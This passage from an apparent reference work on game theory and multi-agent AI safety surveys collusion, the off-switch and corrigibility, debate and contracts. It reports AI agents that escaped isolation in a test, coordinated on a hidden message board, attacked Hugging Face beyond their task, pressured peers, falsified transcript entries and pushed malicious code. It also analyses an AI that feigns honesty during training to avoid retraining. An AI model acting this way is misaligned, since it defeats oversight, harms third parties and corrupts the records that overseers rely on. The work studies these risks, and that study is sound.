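Training has produced the largest measured reductions in collusion, though in insider trading rather than pricing. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave open models inside information about a merger and the chance to trade on it. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35% of runs and teams of three in 68%. Training the models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, cut the teams' rate to 37%. The share of runs in which teams traded, lied about it and kept lying when questioned fell from 62% to 30%.

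In a second method, a small model trained to be honest corrected a larger model's answers word by word. In one of the hardest settings, where the firm's survival was at stake but the instructions stressed ethics, the method reduced persistent lying by teams from 80% to 3%. It may do less against tacit price-fixing, because sellers can do that without lying.

### The same skills serve both ends

Colluding agents use the cooperative skills that some researchers try to teach. Tit-for-tat, which LOLA agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma, also helps two sellers keep prices high. In work by Nakamura and colleagues, one of the harmless-looking messages in a secret channel suggested that two agents avoid duplicating work, as a good team should.

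Keeping promises can also be harmful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. If Opus 5 had been more trustworthy, it would have been a better partner, but also more dangerous as a member of a cartel. A general reward for cooperation can't distinguish helpful cooperation from collusion, because they differ in how they affect people outside the agreement. Training would have to count customers' losses as well as sellers' gains.

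In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a collusion case under European law similarly requires an agreement or some other coordination between firms. Emails that set a minimum price look like an agreement, though courts would still have to decide how far it binds owners who never asked for one. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, then moved towards it anyway. But sellers that only watch public prices and respond to them generally break no law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

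*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposes banning pricing programs that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting them. Investigators could give a program invented price histories and see how it reacts, which they can't do with a human manager. The same test could work on a language model if investigators had its prompt and notes. But a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, so investigators would need a way to tell punishment from ordinary competition.

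## Does aligning each agent make a group of agents safe?

Agents can form a cartel even when each one does what its owner asked. A group may lack a safety property that every member has, in which case researchers say the property does not compose.

Suppose ten agents each serve a different user. Each agent can take an action, such as flooding a shared booking system with requests, that gives its own user a benefit of 3 but does 0.5 of harm to each of the ten users, including its own. Acting gains the agent's user 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 whatever the other agents do, so a faithful agent acts. If all ten act, each user gains 3 and loses 10 × 0.5 = 5, ending at −2. If none act, every user ends at 0.

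This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and no agent has disobeyed or misunderstood its user. Whether the agents count as aligned depends on whose wishes alignment covers. An agent that gave all ten users equal weight would value the action at −2 and refuse to take it. It would also refuse if it gave its own user a weight of 1 and each of the other nine a weight w above 5/9, because 2.5 − 4.5w would be negative. But a user who wants the extra 2.5 would then have a reason to switch to an agent that gives other users less weight.

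Monitoring each agent separately may not make the group safe either. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other copies of Claude. A filter that checked each request separately could judge most of them correctly and still miss the operation. People directed this campaign, so it is a case of misuse, not of agents coordinating without permission.

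### Agents that would wait alone but not together

The ten users have conflicting interests, but *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that human control can fail even when the agents and their overseer all receive the same payoff. The paper studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

Their starting point is a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth u, which the person knows and the agent doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. The person approves the action with probability

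e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. By waiting, the agent benefits from the person's knowledge but risks a wrong decision. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. If its beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it acts without asking, and below it switches itself off.

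Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents are off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent in any pure equilibrium would prefer another action to waiting.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, the firm gets that campaign's value, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm gets 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were off. The table shows each agent's expected payoff when neither is off, with agent 1's first.

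| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by acting, whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best response is to act too. Both agents acting is the only pure equilibrium, although each has a higher expected payoff if both wait.

If agent 2 acts anyway, the firm gets u₂ without campaign 1 and 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ with it, so agent 1's action adds z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 is now playing the one-agent game with z in place of u₁. It expects z to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of z is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so agent 1 would wait only if it expected z to be at most 0.16. Although agent 1 is unsure whether its campaign is worth running, it is surer that its campaign is better than agent 2's.

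If the two values added up, z would equal u₁ and agent 2's presence would make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then composes for any number of agents. But small departures from addition can break this, even when the agents agree about the campaigns. Suppose each campaign has an expected value of 0.4, and running both brings a bonus of 0.15. Each agent then expects its action to add 0.55 if the other acts, which is above the limit of 0.5.

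The result depends on the agents choosing at the same time, being unable to communicate and not revising their beliefs. They must also have reason to distrust the manager's judgement, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager made no mistakes. Each agent must also be able to override the manager, so a lock the agents couldn't bypass would prevent the failure.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler example involving two nations' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. This is a stag hunt, in which waiting is worthwhile only if the other system is at least one-third likely to wait. A visible commitment to wait could therefore help.

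### Does training against a fixed world leave a gap?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call AI development solipsistic when it assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are just patterns to predict. They imagine three restaurant-booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users. Each system does its own task well, but restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants.

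The argument uses three definitions:

- Endogenous non-stationarity means that releasing an agent changes its environment, because others respond to it.
- The train-test-deploy gap is the agent's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded.
- Training is self-undermining when a change that improves the first kind of performance worsens the second.

Suppose one more phantom booking adds 2 to an agent's score on past data, but provokes overbooking that subtracts 3 from its real performance. Its score rises by 2 while its real performance falls by a net 1, so training is self-undermining. If the overbooking subtracted only 1, real performance would rise by 1. The score would overstate the improvement, but training on past data would still help.

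Trivedi and colleagues prove that training is self-undermining if the other agents best-respond smoothly, the agent's gains depend on the others staying as they were, and their responses harm the agent enough to outweigh those gains. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition, and no agent can carry it out alone. They conclude that developers should build for cooperation from the start by testing agents against partners that adapt, designing institutions along with the agents, and preserving people's skills and control over decisions.

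Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent could not reliably predict how others will respond, because a new system creates situations with no precedent, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many interacting parties to model. They add that an agent that predicted perfectly would still deny people a say in decisions that affect them.

The point about reactions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction can remain correct after everyone has responded to it, as every player's expectations do in a Nash equilibrium. The harder problem is that a game may have several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, and data from before the release may not show which one will follow. The point about people having a say is a good reason not to let one system decide for everyone, but it doesn't show that such a system would fail to cooperate.

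Two results described earlier also weaken the argument. Claude Fable 5.1's programs for the cooking game coordinated well with unfamiliar partners, and Piche and colleagues' models became greedy even though they trained with partners that were also adapting.

The argument therefore shows that isolated training is incomplete, because a developer can't tell from a good score against a fixed world what will happen once others respond. It doesn't establish the stronger claim in the title, which depends on how large and harmful the responses are and whether later testing and retraining could correct for them.

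### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

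Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks made impossible by flaws in the test. They found traces of other agents on a shared server and began leaving messages there. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. The agents recognised that this was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research. Anderson notes that OpenAI had earlier erased a similar message board without noticing it, and the agents set up another.

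Some agents gave up their chances of success to help the group. METR describes agents that risked breaking their task to test an idea, and several crashed or ended their runs while sending useful information back. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. In November, i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reported on an analysis of these cases by Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. One agent doubted whether giving up its remaining time was worthwhile until others persuaded it.

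Rubin suggests three possible causes: training that makes models agreeable, human writing full of self-sacrifice, and training that rewards a group's success. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent* proposes a fourth, that agents that have learned to follow instructions in their environment might sacrifice their own score even if they were never trained on a group reward. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role.

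Self-interest could explain some cases too. An agent with an impossible task will fail if it does nothing, so even a risky experiment is worth trying if it might make the task easier. One recruiter told an agent that it was already disqualified and had no score to lose. But self-interest doesn't explain why an agent would end its run to send others information it could no longer use.

Researchers had already disagreed about how to interpret apparent loyalty among agents. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai suggests that agents that behaved this way in a laboratory study may have been imitating how people protect one another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a thorough search for causes would require running the models involved and examining their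 training data. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of that data to see what changes.

The investigation had other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's own report covers what happened before and after. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to METR's conclusions was removed except where its report notes otherwise. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found the model's work often unreliable. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

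Anderson describes a second case of unauthorized coordination, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During cybersecurity tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. The model also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### How much of the harm comes from single models?

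Better alignment of each model might have prevented both incidents. The OpenAI agents generally found the message board because they were already trying to cheat, and an agent that refused to cheat would have had little reason to look for it. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how a group of well-aligned agents would behave under normal safeguards. Anthropic likewise attributes several failures in its laboratory groups to habits of individual models.

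But working as a group made the problem worse. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it isn't clear how strongly such behaviour spreads, because the agents that found the board may have been unusually receptive.

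Tests of single agents can also miss the risk that many agents fail at once. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving. If their failures are independent, one agent misbehaves on average, and the chance that ten or more do is negligible. If they are copies that all respond to the same trigger, there is a 1% chance that all 100 misbehave at once. Testing one agent would find the same 1% rate in both cases. Anderson recommends monitoring a group with models from a different family, so that a trigger that affects the agents is less likely to affect their monitors.

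The opposing view therefore explains much of what happened at OpenAI, but not the theoretical examples of the ten agents and the advertising campaigns, where no agent is defective. The closest experimental evidence of such a case comes from the pricing programs described earlier, which pursued the profits their designers asked for and ended up overcharging customers.

### Institutions for agents

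Developers can also change the rules under which agents interact. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues. That proposal considers the possibility that general intelligence will come from many specialised agents that trade and delegate work, rather than from one model that has all the abilities. Developers would then have to make the whole system safe, including its markets and communication channels. The proposal calls for benchmarks, test environments and governance standards for such systems.

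Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, what an agent loses by taking each action, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and rewards and penalties are meant to make compliance each agent's best response, even if training failed to give it good values.

In the ten-agent example, suppose an agent that acts has probability q of being caught and given a penalty of 10. Acting is then worth 2.5 − 10q to the agent, so the penalty deters it if q is above 1/4. The system could instead charge an agent 4.5 for acting, which is the total loss to the other nine users. An action worth 3 to the agent's own user would then be worth −2 to the agent, so the agent wouldn't take it. An action worth 6 would still be worth 6 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 1, which is also the combined net gain to all ten users.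 This charge follows the same principle as a VCG payment, and it requires the system to know the users' losses.

*Institutional AI* is a theoretical paper whose authors test the approach separately in a simulated market. Penalties also work only on agents that respond to them. They did little to stop the main offender in the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied.

Reputation depends on agents keeping a recognisable identity. Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can favour cooperative agents if they interact repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish cheats. They argue that AI agents often don't meet these conditions, because many interactions are anonymous and an owner can retrain an agent or release it under another name.

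The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the start of this reference shows how much a defector can gain by changing names. Over an average of 2.5 rounds, a cooperator earns 7.5 and a constant defector earns 6.5. But a defector that takes a new name every round, and meets partners that trust newcomers, earns 5 per round, or 12.5 in all. If registering a name carries a fee f, the cooperator pays it once and keeps 7.5 − f, while the defector pays it every round and keeps 12.5 − 2.5f. Cooperation then earns more only if f is above about 3.3, almost half of what an honest agent would otherwise earn.

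Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about the effects of identifying agents. When the system signed every action but enforced no rules, there was as much crime as without signatures. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of five paired comparisons, but a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five. Some offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

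The agents in that town had no way to tamper with the record, but OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests, and can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Institutions that rely on records will have to keep them where the agents they govern can't change them.

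## Can the relation between a person and an AI be analysed as a game?

The previous section's analysis of two advertising agents with a shared manager grew out of a simpler game between one person and one AI. Researchers have modelled this relation by treating the AI as an assistant that is unsure what the person wants, a worker with an incomplete contract, an adviser with its own aims, or one of two debaters before a judge.

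### An assistant that is unsure what the person wants

In an assistance game, the person and the AI get the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The AI has to learn this from what the person says and does. The off-switch game described earlier (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016) is a small game of this kind.

Suppose an AI is thinking of cancelling a subscription for its user. It believes that cancelling is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options compare as follows:

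- If it acts without asking, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0.
- If it lets the user decide, the user allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person pressing the switch is evidence that the action is bad. If lightning tripped the switch at random, that would carry no such information, and the AI would have no reason to leave the switch working.

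The advantage depends on how unsure the AI is and how reliable the person is. If the action is good with probability p and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1).

| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
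| 0.99 | 0.02 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |

Deferring is worthwhile only if the person errs no more often than the AI would by following its own best guess. An AI that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes an AI is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

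An overconfident AI may act when it should defer to the user. If it puts the chance at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the user errs 2% of the time, it acts without asking. The user then gets 2 on average, instead of the 5.8 from deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) therefore warns against building AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. In its model, an AI facing a person who isn't fully rational leaves the switch alone only if it is unsure of that person's preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also drops the assumption that the AI can always trust the person to be rational.

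An AI has less reason to defer to a person as it becomes more confident that it knows their wishes, even when that confidence is justified. The model also assumes that the AI already aims at whatever is good for the person, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

### A reward as an incomplete contract

Developers can't install that aim directly. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, which scores what the system does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with hiring someone. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't check some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing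 game, the program kept circling through targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over. A worker paid on the same terms would walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so the law, her reputation and her conscience in effect add the missing term to her contract.

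Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that alignment will similarly need an AI that can consult norms outside its own reward function. They don't think developers could build in a fixed list of norms. For example, breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong even then if the patients considered the vase sacred.

Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human text, but knowing the norms is only part of what guides the worker, who also expects to suffer for breaking them. Many of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that doing so was outside their task.

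The economics of contracts can also help designers decide what to reward. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that engineers may likewise need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, so that it still makes room for other drivers.

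They also suggest a way to detect misalignment. The further an AI's aims are from the person's, the more it loses by being overruled, so its willingness to ask for guidance might show how well aligned it is. But if the test only counted its questions, an AI could look aligned by asking only where it already agrees with the person.

### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

The person may not know what the AI can do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asks which contract guarantees an owner the most profit when the agent may have options the owner has never thought of.

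Suppose the owner knows of one method the agent can use, which produces $1,500 and costs the agent $100 in effort. Under a linear contract that pays the agent a third of whatever it produces, this method earns the agent $500 − $100 = $400. The agent will use a method the owner doesn't know about only if that method earns the agent at least as much, so the agent's pay will be at least $400 whichever method it uses. The owner keeps twice what the agent is paid, so the owner gets at least $800.

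Other contracts may guarantee much less. Suppose the owner pays a $500 bonus for any output of $600 or more. An agent that can produce exactly $600 without effort will do so, collect the bonus and leave the owner $100. Under the linear contract, the same output would earn the agent only $200. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the owner more than the best linear one, which here pays the agent about 26% and guarantees the owner about $825. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that an owner may do better by choosing at random among linear contracts.

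Carroll's argument assumes that neither output nor the agent's pay can fall below zero. It fails if sabotage can make output negative, because the agent doesn't share the loss. Suppose an unknown method makes $3,000 nine times in ten and loses $100,000 otherwise. The agent gets $1,000 when the method works and nothing when it fails, an average of $900, so it prefers this method to the known one even though the owner loses $8,200 on average.

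Carroll's formula can allow for such losses by paying the agent a share of everything above the worst possible outcome. With these numbers, though, the owner's best guarantee is a loss of about $4,800, so the owner does better not to use the agent. Economists would normally make the agent bear the losses by selling it the business, but an AI has nothing to pay with. Carroll also says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal privately from harmful actions, such as stealing the output.

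The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers sabotage too important to assume away. In its research agenda, it asks what contract or mechanism would be best if measures that make harm less likely also make the AI less useful.

### Advice from an AI with other aims

People increasingly use AI for advice, which they can ignore. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser with private information in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

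Suppose the right amount for a firm to spend on software is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only its AI adviser knows the amount. The AI wants the firm to spend $10 more than that. If the firm believed any exact figure the AI gave, the AI would overstate the right amount by $10, so the firm can't take exact figures at face value.

In the most informative equilibrium, the AI says "low" if the right amount is below $30 and "high" if it is above. The firm then spends $15 or $65, the middle of each range. When the right amount is $30, the AI would like the firm to spend $40, which is $25 from both $15 and $65, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the AI's bias were $25 or more, the firm would learn nothing from its message.

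Advisers can also influence a decision without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a test that, out of every 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

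The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. An AI that chose which sources to search or which tests to run could steer a person in the same way, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with its reports. It would help if the person, or someone else without a stake in the result, chose the tests.

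A stricter standard of proof would help too. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best test would flag about three innocent defendants instead of 30, and about 97% of verdicts would be right. But the judge would have to keep to that standard and acquit even a defendant who was 60% likely to be guilty. AISI asks a related question, whether limiting the form of an AI's messages would make it reveal more.

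Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result. An AI that runs its own tests and reports on them may be able to do both. If so, its reports are cheap talk again. The judge also has to know exactly how the test works and which states of the world are possible. Tadepalli, an economist who tries to apply the model to AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that listing those states will be practically impossible in most cases.

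Another difficulty is that a forecast can affect the event it describes. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas the bank may survive if the AI predicts that it will. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a reward for accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the better outcome. AISI lists what to reward in such cases as an open question.

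### Two AIs before a judge

In the court example, a defence lawyer who could order further tests on the 60 flagged defendants would clear the 30 innocent ones. AI debate relies on the same kind of opposition. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

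Honesty might win because a false answer has to rest on a false step, and the judge needs to check only that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function to a call to an outside library and cites its documentation. The opponent replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

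This fails if neither debater can find the false step. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but no known fast method finds them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which. If he picks a range at random and Alice splits it into ten again, the chance that his range contains a factor after six rounds is one in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

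Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is to let Bob be unsure:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities were, but only if she named the direction correctly.

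In the example, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't point to a large error and gains little from her false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without using vastly more computing power than Alice, if she splits each claim into only a few parts. The bound on the computing power he needs grows eightfold with each extra part.

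This also limits what an honest prover can prove. If her argument has 20 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 36% chance. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for "stable" arguments, in which small errors about the parts can't change the conclusion much. It rejects true claims that have only unstable proofs. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

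*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance of catching her with one random check, and about a 94% chance with ten. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

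In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question, as it is for bidders in a second-price auction. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not analyse. A better protocol will need assumptions about how people judge.

### Debate in practice

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Some judges read a debate, and others read a single adviser's argument for an assigned answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

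| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but not after hearing from a single adviser. Even after a debate, they did only moderately better than a coin toss. When several people judged and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

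Debaters can sway people through style as well as substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing meant to stick. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one language model, so the result shows that such tricks can work but doesn't show how often they would occur.

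*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of language models on coding and logic problems. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

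Debate is meant mainly for training, where a model has many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model only had to persuade the judge, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak.

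But the critic needed a word limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They acknowledge that short critiques can leave out useful detail.

### Players whose payoffs can change

Game theorists usually take the players' payoffs as given. AISI points out that training can change an AI's payoffs in response to what it does, and that an AI that knows this may try to prevent the change. Suppose an AI adviser gains 3 each time it gives biased advice. If it gives biased advice once in training, the developers retrain it, and it loses the chance to give such advice in 100 later conversations. It does better to give up 3 now and gain 300 later, so for as long as it believes it is in training, it gives honest advice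 and its behaviour looks the same as an honest adviser's.

Such an AI is a problem for each model in this section. It might defer to the off switch only to avoid correction, or accept a contract it plans to break. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted in 2018 that an AI might withhold information so that people would not change its reward. AISI asks how this awareness would change debate, and suggests that if an AI is unsure whether it is in training, researchers could model it as a player with imperfect memory. Developers could also train an AI to care very little about the future, which would give it much less reason to protect its payoffs or seek power. AISI asks how much less useful this would make the AI.

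The two sides in a debate may not be independent. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model argued both sides. Zero-sum rewards give debaters no reason to collude within a debate, but they might collude if both cared about something outside it. AISI asks what "independent" has to mean for such methods to work.

Real players also don't reason as the theorems assume. Language models often bid below their value in second-price auctions, even though bidding their true value is the dominant strategy. A proof that honesty is dominant in a debate therefore doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. Theorists of debate usually represent limited reasoning as limited computing time, and some set no limit at all. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models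 would need as few checks as its theory predicts.

AISI asks whether other accounts of limited reasoning, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict different outcomes. It suggests studying games in which both the person and the AI are limited, but the person much more so. Theorists would first have to define what makes one player "more capable" than another, which AISI also lists as an open question.

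## Who works on strategic AI, and how is the work organised?

Most research on strategic agents comes from four communities that each started with a different problem. They now share many methods and some members, but they still disagree about the work's purpose.

### Four communities

The oldest of the four is distributed AI, the study of how several programs can solve a problem together. According to Dafoe and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly simulated groups of agents. In the 1990s they began building systems for jobs that no single machine controls, such as running markets, responding to disasters and sharing resources. The field became known as multi-agent systems, and in 2002 three of its meetings merged to form the AAMAS conference. Much of the work assumed that agents shared a goal, but in 1997 Sarit Kraus argued that researchers should also study agents whose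 interests partly conflict.

Algorithmic game theory began with computer scientists who wanted to know how quickly a machine can find an equilibrium and how to design auctions for software bidders. Their main conference, EC, started in 1999 as a meeting on electronic commerce, and the letters now stand for "Economics and Computation". Much of the work on PPAD and learned auctions described earlier belongs to this tradition.

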